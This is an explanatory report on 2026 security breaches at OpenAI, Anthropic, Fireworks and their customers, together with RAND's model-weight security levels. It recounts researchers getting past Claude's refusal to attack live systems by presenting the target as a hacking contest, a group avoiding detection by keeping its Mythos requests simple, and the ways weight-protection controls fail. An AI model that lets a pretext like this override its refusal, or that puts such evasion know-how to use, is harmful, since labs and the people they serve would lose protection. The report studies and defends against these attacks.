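In 2026 two small security companies broke into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic and then told the labs how they had done it. On 25 July, three researchers at Hacktron used OpenAI's help forum to take over employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository. The breach became public in September. In October it emerged that AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Both labs invite and reward reports of security flaws, but it is unclear whether either group had permission for everything it did.

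### The usual way to report a flaw

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately, the company repairs it, and the two agree on what to publish and when. Waiting avoids telling attackers about the flaw before customers have a repair to install, and publishing afterward tells other users of the same software that they need to update. When many companies depend on the same software, someone must also decide who is told early. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws discovered by AI leaves this decision to the software's maintainers.

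US law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, so even well-intentioned researchers need permission. Companies therefore publish rules on which systems outsiders may test and how, and they usually promise not to sue anyone who follows them. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent civil lawsuits, and a company cannot give permission to test a system that belongs to someone else.

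Many companies pay for reports through bug bounty programmes, which gives researchers a reason to come forward, but the process still depends on someone taking the report seriously. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked one user's private data to another. OpenAI reopened the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000, but Uzonyi was still waiting for approval to publish the full account.

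### From the help forum to OpenAI's code

Discourse makes the software for OpenAI's help forum and hosts the forum. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Harsh Jaiswal (rootxharsh), Mohan Pedhapati (s1r1us) and Rahul Maini (iamnoooob) say they chose the forum because members can log in with their OpenAI accounts. They suspected that whoever controlled the forum could use those logins to get further.

The researchers started on 23 July, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and found a flaw in the software that processed pictures uploaded to the forum. The software's developers had fixed the flaw the year before, but the forum's copy still had it. One version of Claude could not turn the flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic released a stronger version on the evening of 24 July, and by the next morning the researchers had administrator rights on the forum. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI.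 OpenAI's OpSec Did*, adds that Claude refused to attack live systems, and that the researchers got round this by making the target look like part of a hacking contest.

Control of the forum would have been of little use without a second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several services. OpenAI had configured it so that whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, including employees. Trent considers this the real failure, because a break-in at any other service with the same login would have had the same result. That seems right, since OpenAI can limit what a forum login gives access to but cannot keep every flaw out of software that another company runs.

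The researchers obtained working sessions without needing anyone's password, which let them use whatever the employees had connected to their accounts. One employee had connected Codex to GitHub. People also connect Slack and email so that an AI model can do more of their work. Because of these connections, someone who gets into an account can now reach a company's code, when previously they would have found little more than old conversations.

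The researchers reached OpenAI's main internal repository through Codex. The repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*. To prove their access without learning anything sensitive, the researchers proposed a change to one explanatory text file. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* says the flaw could also have allowed copying of OpenAI's private repositories. The researchers did not try this, but an account that can propose changes to code can normally read it too.

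Proposing a malicious code change might have done further damage. The TanStack attacker got in by proposing a change that the project's build system ran automatically. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's build system would have run an outsider's code with access to useful credentials, and the researchers were right not to test this.

### Fixed in fourteen hours

Hacktron sent its first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on Saturday 25 July, about three hours after taking over the forum. It was between 1 and 3 a.m. in San Francisco. The researchers took over the employees' accounts only after sending this report, from about 13:30. They added the result to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed the problem. Deutscher dates these events to June, but the researchers' hour-by-hour timeline puts them in July.

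OpenAI probably learned of the intrusion from the report. Hacktron tested the same kind of flaw at many companies, and only Shopify noticed, according to Trent. Yet some of the attacks worked only after thousands of uploads, according to *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026). At OpenAI, any warning signs from the uploads would have appeared on Discourse's servers, where OpenAI's analysts may not have been able to see them. The account takeovers did involve OpenAI's own systems, but the researchers used genuine sessions there, which look much like an employee's normal activity.

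Fourteen hours is fast for repairing a login system, especially on a weekend. But OpenAI received the first report at least three and a half hours before the researchers took over the employees' accounts. If someone on duty had read it and disconnected the forum from the login system, the takeover might have failed. Six days earlier, OpenAI had taken five and a half hours to act on an alert about its own agents that also arrived early on a weekend morning.

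The repair protected accounts from then on, but OpenAI would have to search its login records to learn whether anyone had used the same route before Hacktron did.

On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Trent contrasts this with the far larger sum a buyer might have paid for a copy of the repository. A bounty need not match that price, since many researchers would never sell to a thief and a published success attracts customers. The wider project also cost less than $3,000 in AI use. Even so, $6,500 is a modest payment for a route to a frontier lab's source code.

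OpenAI has since raised its rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for exceptional findings remains $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron was too early to qualify.

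### Business software at Anthropic

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) draws on a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral's agents also got in by exploiting flaws in another company's business software, which Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records.

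It is not public whether the agents used stolen credentials. They may well have, since business software often stores tokens for the services it connects to, and a flaw can expose those tokens.

The 12-hour figure excludes the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents then found a route through the business software in less than 12 hours. Even counting the earlier days, that is fast, and the extra time would not deter a real attacker.

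The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Anthropic's account of the response in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It disabled the business software until the vendor confirmed a fix, and it informed federal officials, which OpenAI had not done in 2023. It said it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

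If that account is complete, Anthropic did better than OpenAI, which learned of its intrusion from the intruders. But "some of the activity" could mean most of it or a single alert. The dates of the entry and the alert are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the agents had been inside before the alert.

Anthropic also said that the researchers had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. That list does not include research ideas, and according to 凤凰网, the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, much like the staff discussions that an intruder read at OpenAI in 2023. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, so Anthropic may have lost little, but a thief with the same access would have read more.

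The Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

### Whether the researchers had permission

Hacktron took its first step without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI had explicitly excluded the forum from its bounty programme, and it said the reward recognised the flaw in its login system, "not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI could hardly have authorised an attack on another company's servers anyway. Hacktron reported the first flaw to Discourse the same day, but only after using it on a live site.

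The rest of the case largely follows the usual disclosure procedure. OpenAI and Discourse both heard privately within a day. Discourse had a fix ready on the Monday and published a warning to its customers on the Tuesday. Hacktron waited until September to describe the route into OpenAI, and it removed the link to its code proposal at OpenAI's request.

The takeover of employees' accounts is harder to defend, because Hacktron had already sent its report. The researchers could have shown most of the danger by taking over ChatGPT accounts of their own. But a company may underrate a report without a convincing demonstration, and Uzonyi's experience suggests that this happens. OpenAI's new reward rules also pay more for high-quality reports, and the company says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers, so researchers have a financial reason to go further despite the legal risk.

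Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the rules. 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral's agents worked under Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules, did not truthfully disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment. The agents' records could at least show whether Cathedral disclosed everything. A complete record is especially important when AI agents do the testing, because they can take thousands of actions that nobody watches, and the company being tested needs to know about any account or file they left behind.

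The disclosure was also less orderly than in Hacktron's case. The public learned of the intrusion from a newspaper that had seen a draft, while the two companies still disagreed about what the draft said. The early publicity probably put few people at risk if, as Anthropic's account implies, the vendor had already fixed the problem. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so it had a commercial reason to make the finding sound alarming, and Anthropic had a reason to play it down.

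Permission for outside testing is easier to settle in advance. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would test its defences alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models. Four days later it announced that Hacktron would examine the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). That work covers the kind of weakness Hacktron had exploited in July, although OpenAI still cannot authorise attacks on the outside services.

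### What a friendly break-in can prove

A successful break-in proves that a route existed at the time, but several days of failed attempts are mildly reassuring at best. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's own software contains a flaw that would let an outsider in, and that a team like Cathedral's would find such a flaw 30% of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85).

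Neither group is known to have tried to reach model weights, so their failure to reach them is little evidence that the weights are safe. Access to salaries and sales contacts doesn't mean that the weights were in danger either, because a lab can separate its office systems from those that hold weights. A break-in to the office systems matters to the weights only if something connects the two, such as a key that an engineer once pasted into Slack. Access to OpenAI's repository is more worrying for the weights, since a thief could search its code for credentials or try to change it.

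The tests are more informative about monitoring. Hacktron's noisy testing went unnoticed almost everywhere, so a quieter thief would probably have gone unnoticed too. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of the work of fast AI agents, but it might still miss a patient person who opens a few files a day.

A company can learn the most by comparing its alerts with a full list of what the intruder did. Hired testers can provide that list, unlike real thieves. If the list has 200 actions and the monitoring flagged 30 of them, the company can review the other 170 and decide which should have raised an alert. Anthropic could do this with Cathedral's intrusion only if it had a list it trusted.

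### The dates

OpenAI contained Hacktron's intrusion within 18 hours of the forum takeover, and the public learned of it 50 days after OpenAI did. Too few dates in the Anthropic case are public to calculate either interval.

| | OpenAI: Hacktron | Anthropic: Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 25 July 2026, 05:00–06:00 UTC (forum); 13:30–15:30 UTC (employees' accounts) | Not public; by 26 October 2026 |
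| Detection | 25 July, no earlier than 08:00 UTC if the report was the first warning | Not public; before Cathedral's report for some of the activity |
| Who detected it | Apparently nobody at OpenAI before Hacktron's report | Anthropic's monitoring, for some of the activity |
| Containment | 25 July, by 22:49 UTC | The same day, according to Anthropic; date not public |
| Disclosure to authorities | Not public | Federal officials; date not public |
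| Disclosure to the public | 28 July, by Discourse (flaw in the forum software only); 13 September, by Hacktron | 26 October, by The Washington Post |

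## Contractors and suppliers: the Mythos access of April 2026 and the Fireworks breaches of October

Hacktron and Cathedral both got into AI labs through software from other companies. Intruders can also get in through outside companies' logins and stored data. In April 2026, a private online group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In October, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, twice in less than three weeks. Some of the people whose data they took did not hear about it until November.

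### Why outsiders have access

Labs rely on other companies at nearly every stage of a model's development. Data contractors hire people to write and grade the examples that models learn from, evaluators test models before release, and cloud providers own many of the computers the labs use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors for model development. Such outside companies need some of a lab's data or a login to its models, but the lab rarely sees their logs and has little control over how their employees protect their passwords.

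The weak point in April was a contractor, but early customers are also a possible route for outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos to eight large companies and about 40 other organisations to test and secure their own systems. If each of these 48 had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. The risk may be lower than 1% at a large bank and much higher at a small firm.

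### From LiteLLM to the model's address

The reported chain of breaches began when TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, compromised the open-source tool LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that another group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised tool to get into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models' answers. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about job candidates. Mercor also handled data from AI labs, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

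The only part of this data that mattered for Mythos was the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that the Mercor breach had revealed this format. Members of a private channel on the chat service Discord used it to guess where Mythos would be. The channel was for people looking for information about unreleased models, and they used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that labs had left publicly visible.

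Scanners that look for leaked keys would not flag a leaked address format, and nobody can revoke it as they could a credential. Anthropic could have changed the format after the Mercor breach if it knew the format had leaked, but a lab needs to check who is requesting access rather than rely on secret addresses.

The group passed that check using the access one member had as a worker at an Anthropic contractor. According to SiliconANGLE, the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. Jungco writes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it was not clear which company this was.

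The worker may have been allowed to test Mythos and wrongly shared that access. It seems more likely that the account was meant for other models and had more rights than it needed, because an authorised Mythos tester would not have had to guess the address. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which fits that explanation. Under least privilege, the server would have refused an account with no permission to use Mythos, even if the group guessed the address correctly.

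The connection to LiteLLM is loose, because the group was already searching elsewhere for Anthropic's naming habits and might have worked out the address without Mercor's data. But the address would probably have been useless without the contractor's access.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed very little of this. On 21 April a spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no indication the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The details about the Discord group, the contractor's worker and the Mercor data come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen.

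Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group almost certainly had access at the time. Bloomberg's claims that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and that it never used the model for hacking, are less certain, and anyone close to the group had a reason to make it look harmless.

Anthropic had announced Mythos earlier in April, so if the starting date is right, the group had been using the model for at most 20 days when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Anthropic's statement mentions only a report, which suggests that the company learned of the access from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would miss such tasks. Monitoring accounts might have worked better, because the group was using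 a contractor's login to access a model that the contractor may never have had to test.

The group still had access when the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). VKTR later reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had revoked their access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* presents the case as a warning against relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls. A lab that uses outside testers needs both vendor environments and technical controls, and a list of the models each account may use is one of the controls that is easier to set up.

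### Using a model without having its weights

The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights. A user sends text to the lab's computers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those computers. The lab can record each request, refuse some and close the account. A thief with a copy of the weights escapes these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the lab has no way to undo this.

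Guarding a model's weights is not enough, because unauthorised use of the model can also do lasting harm. Anthropic considers Mythos better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. If someone in the group had asked Mythos how to break into a widely used program, they would still have had the answer after Anthropic closed the account. A group could also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, although that usually takes so many requests that the lab has a fair chance of noticing.

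### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open-weight models on its servers for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

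The second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The breach included tens of thousands of files, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), and some contained customer data.

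*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks began notifying customers of the first intrusion on 7 October. The company initially said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it announced that intruders had seen billing addresses, invoices, payment records and account balances, and that for a limited set of customers they had also reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete" model weights.

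The coverage does not make clear which intrusion exposed the datasets and weights. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the first, while *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes it to the second. If Claims Journal is right, Fireworks' early reassurance was mistaken, and customers who relied on it lost a month. If Cornelißen is right, the reassurance may have been correct when Fireworks gave it.

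The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. 林 takes it to mean partial weights, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes it to mean the weights of unfinished models. Half of a model's weights are normally of little use, but an unfinished model can work well if its training was nearly complete. A customised open-weight model may also consist of the public model and a small file of changes, so a thief would need only that file. However, these were customers' models, not a frontier lab's.

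### Which credentials Fireworks could revoke

Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, according to 杨. It also removed unnecessary permissions, blocked the intruder's ways of creating new credentials, isolated the affected systems and temporarily switched off some services, including the feature that let customers upload and download datasets themselves. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

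Fireworks could not revoke the keys that customers had stored with it, because other companies had issued them. Each customer had to work out which of its keys Fireworks held and replace them, and could do so only after being warned.

Fireworks has linked the first intrusion to a criminal group involved in LLMjacking, which means stealing access to AI models and reselling it. This motive makes the need for speed clearer, since Greig reports that Google's investigators saw cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that those three companies were also breached that autumn as hackers harvested tokens for AI services.

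### What happened to Uber and Cursor

On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the supplier, and Uber's alerts never went off, according to David. Fireworks had started containing the intrusion the day before, so its first measures had evidently not cut off every stolen credential.

The supplier told Uber about the breach on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections. By 13 October Uber knew that the intruder had reached personal information. Its notice to those affected, dated 10 November according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), did not name the supplier. TechCrunch identified Fireworks as the supplier three days later. Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For a Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that the breach affected more than 149,000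 people.

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area with records of past coding sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that an attacker obtained the key and copied the records. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business tools, and from there into archived source code and customer support conversations, where users had sent more credentials.

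The attacker used one stolen credential, a key that one company had given to another, to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The malware carried Anthropic's name, but Anthropic's own software was not at fault.

Cursor's *Security notice* told users about the malicious extension the same day. Two weeks later, Cursor explained that the attack had started at Fireworks. Cursor says it discovered the attack through its own monitoring. It does not give the date the attacker took the key, so it is unclear whether an earlier warning from Fireworks would have helped. The key's read-only permission gave little protection because the records contained other credentials with wider rights.

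### What Notion told its users

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify conversations with its AI assistant for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the warnings the company received.

On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that someone had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the data and found only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data the intruder had reached. Notion found chat transcripts in that data and wrote to the affected customers on 9 November.

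Notion was sensible to disconnect before the facts were clear, since doing so had little downside and could have prevented further loss. Deleting the data was riskier because, although it removed files an intruder might come back for, it may also have left Notion more dependent on Fireworks to establish what had been there.

Notion told users that the incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, where customers keep their shared documents. For most of those workspaces, the stolen transcripts weren't labeled with their author or origin. The text itself can still identify someone, and a password in it can be used even if its owner isn't named. Notion advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and rotate any credentials they had pasted into its AI assistant.

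By 17 November this was more than a precaution. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion had found exposed keys for other companies' services. Administrators therefore had to find the keys' owners more than a week after Notion's first message.

Fireworks should not have had the transcripts, because it had contractually promised Notion that it would retain no data. Notion discovered during its investigation that Fireworks had retained data, Cornelißen reports. According to 杨, Fireworks says that its inference service, which runs models and returns their answers, keeps no data by default, and that it has no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from that service. Notion's finding and Fireworks's account could both be true if Notion's classification jobs stored their data elsewhere. A customer that relies on such a promise needs to know which services it covers, and ideally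 to test it with a harmless file.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025

OpenAI had been in Notion's position a year earlier. Mixpanel, which measured how people used the website for OpenAI's developer services, discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it handed over the affected dataset. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day.

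The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords or keys. OpenAI warned users about convincing fake emails, which are easier to write with such details. It stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. OpenAI mentioned only users of its developer services in its first notice, then clarified on 19 December that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. It says it had already notified those people directly.

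OpenAI and Notion both stressed that nobody had breached their own systems, so users did not have to worry about everything else those companies held. But users had not chosen Mixpanel or Fireworks, and many had probably never heard of them. Cursor took more responsibility by acknowledging that the incident involved data it had shared and credentials it had issued.

### How the delays add up

When a supplier is breached, its customer's users wait first for the supplier to give the customer the facts, and then for the customer to tell them. The table separates these two delays to show which company could have shortened the wait. The first delay runs from the supplier's discovery to the day the customer received the affected data, or for Uber the first warning. The second runs from that day to the notice sent to those affected. The table assumes that Notion's data leaked in the second Fireworks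 intrusion.

| Supplier and customer | Days at the supplier (*a*) | Days at the customer (*b*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Fireworks and Notion | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Fireworks and Uber | 3 | 32 | 35 |

Notion and OpenAI spent most of the time waiting for their suppliers. If Notion's data leaked in the first intrusion instead, its users waited 34 days. A supplier's quick warning is little help to users if its customer is slow to notify them. Uber was warned within three days, yet its drivers waited longest, including four weeks after Uber established that the intruder had reached personal information. Uber may have needed some of that time to identify the people affected and find their addresses.

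Each extra step in the notification delays the warning. An employee who had pasted a key into Notion's AI assistant had to wait for the warning to pass from Fireworks to Notion and then to an administrator. The thief could start trying the key at once, and hrbrmstr's decoys showed that this can take ten seconds. Cursor bypassed some of these steps by asking the companies that had issued the exposed keys to revoke them, so the keys could stop working before their owners read the email.

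Suppliers can also warn customers before knowing the full extent of a breach. Notion needed only one evening's notice to disconnect from Fireworks. Early warnings are sometimes wrong or incomplete, as Notion's first one was, and customers may start to ignore a supplier that sends too many. But early warnings about stolen credentials are fairly easy to justify, because replacing a key that was never stolen usually does much less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

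### The dates

Fireworks told the public about the first intrusion three days after discovering it, and about the second after 16 days. For the Mythos access, the public can estimate only the period before Bloomberg's report, which was at most 20 days.

| | Anthropic: Mythos | Fireworks: first intrusion | Fireworks: second intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Bloomberg's source | Not public; by 6 October 2026 | 24 October 2026, a day after the attack on the cloud provider |
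| Detection | By 21 April | 6 October | 24 October |
| Who detected it | Apparently journalists, through their source | Fireworks | Fireworks |
| Containment | Not confirmed in the first days after the report | Began on 6 October, but an intruder read Uber's data on 7 October | 24 October, according to Fireworks |
| Disclosure to authorities | Not mentioned in Anthropic's statement | Law enforcement, by 10 November | Law enforcement, by 10 November |
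| Disclosure to customers | Not mentioned in Anthropic's statement | From 7 October; Uber on 9 October | Notion from 2 November, if its data leaked in this intrusion |
| Disclosure to the public | 21 April, by Bloomberg | 9 October, by Fireworks | 9 November, by Fireworks |

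## How model weights are protected: RAND's security levels and the labs' commitments

There is no public sign that any of these intruders copied a frontier lab's model weights. A more determined thief might have succeeded, depending on defences that labs describe only in outline. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's 2024 scale, which grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they should stop. RAND concluded at the time that nobody could yet reach SL5.

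### RAND's five levels

For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI labs, security companies and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, and sorted them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting round that system, for example through a forgotten copy
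- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- eavesdropping, or reaching a network with no outside connection
- physical entry
- supply-chain attacks
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

Attackers had already used the vast majority of these 38 methods against real organisations. RAND also asked the experts how likely each method was to work for each kind of attacker. Eight were probably feasible only for states. The intrusions of 2022 to 2026 mostly involved credentials, software flaws and suppliers, which ordinary criminals can exploit.

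| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A log of access to the weights; a second proof at login; least privilege; no shared accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, strongly encrypted; hardware security keys; break-in tests by outsiders; responders on call day and night |
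| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies; interfaces that resist copying; approval by two people; decoys |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Physically separate storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; encryption while in use |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave |

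Each level includes all the security measures in the levels below it. The measures also cover the lab's wider network, because a thief usually has to cross it to reach the weights. RAND offered them as a guide for security teams, not as a standard that an inspector could apply, so a lab that claims to meet SL3 is relying on its own assessment.

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent only if it would hold after a thief had broken all the others. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing, a thief would beat two layers one time in a hundred and four layers one time in ten thousand. These odds no longer hold if one stolen credential opens several layers. In July, OpenAI's agents found credentials for the security monitoring tool in the same store as the master keys to the package server,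 so one break-in threatened both.

RAND has since extended the approach to research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for them and propose a parallel five-level scale. Other organisations are trying to turn the levels into standards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, notes that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examined the gaps in their security. The agenda of a workshop that month, published by NIST (2026), lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on a set of SL5 requirements for data centres. If these become standards, an outside auditor could check a lab's claim against them.

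### How the main controls work and fail

Every copy of a model's weights must be guarded, so at SL3 a lab keeps only a few, in central stores, and researchers cannot make more. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. One forgotten copy can defeat these limits, however few people have access. In July OpenAI found another version of its locked-away models still running, six days after it believed it had shut them all down.

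The lab also has to put a copy-resistant interface between its researchers and the weights, and such interfaces are hard to design safely. For example, if an interface returns a single weight on request, a program can call it for each weight in turn until it has them all. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models or study their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so a lab would have to replace that software or confine it to an isolated network to meet SL3.

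An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the lab's offices. Researchers can use the weights freely there, provided that nobody carries storage devices in or out. States have spent many years developing ways to breach such networks, often with malware on a USB stick, but an exception made for convenience, such as OpenAI's package server, can be enough. At SL4, a lab continuously tests its isolation by running software inside the protected area that tries to contact the outside world.

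A model that answers customers' questions cannot be completely isolated. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing the data centre into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A diode that points inwards can deliver questions to the model without letting anything out. The answers still need a way out, and the lab has to make sure that nothing else leaves with them.

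Approval by two people protects the weights against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy of the weights. The rule fails if an emergency override lets someone skip it, or if a thief controls two accounts. The second failure is quite possible, since the malicious TanStack packages infected two OpenAI employees' machines in a single attack. At SL4, RAND therefore requires a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect. If a thief used two accounts to propose and approve a change overnight, colleagues would have at least a day to notice.

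A hardware-bound credential is a key stored in a device that never releases it. At each login, the server sends a fresh challenge and the device signs it, which proves that the device holds the key. Malware that copies everything else on a laptop still doesn't get the key. After login, however, many services give the user's browser a session token, which malware can copy. Hacktron's researchers needed only working sessions to use OpenAI employees' accounts. From SL2 upward, RAND limits this danger by requiring people who work with the weights to use the device again after about a minute.

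Lost devices create another weakness, because companies often let staff who lose one log in by an easier method, which a thief can also try. At SL5 the lab would offer no such method, so staff could not recover a lost key. Programs can use keys bound to a chip in their server, but an intruder who controls the server can also use the chip to sign. This is still a large improvement on a key that works from anywhere, because the intruder loses access once removed from the server.

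Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief who controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor. The decryption key never leaves that part. It runs only code that auditors have checked and the lab has signed, and it sends out only the model's answers.

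The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that labs should adopt confidential computing. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. A flaw in the signed code could also leak the weights. The method suits a chatbot, which runs the same code all day, much better than research, where staff may change the code daily.

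### How long it takes to copy a model

An egress limit makes a thief wait. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is B bits per second, copying them takes

t = 8S/B

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. For one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, that is 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

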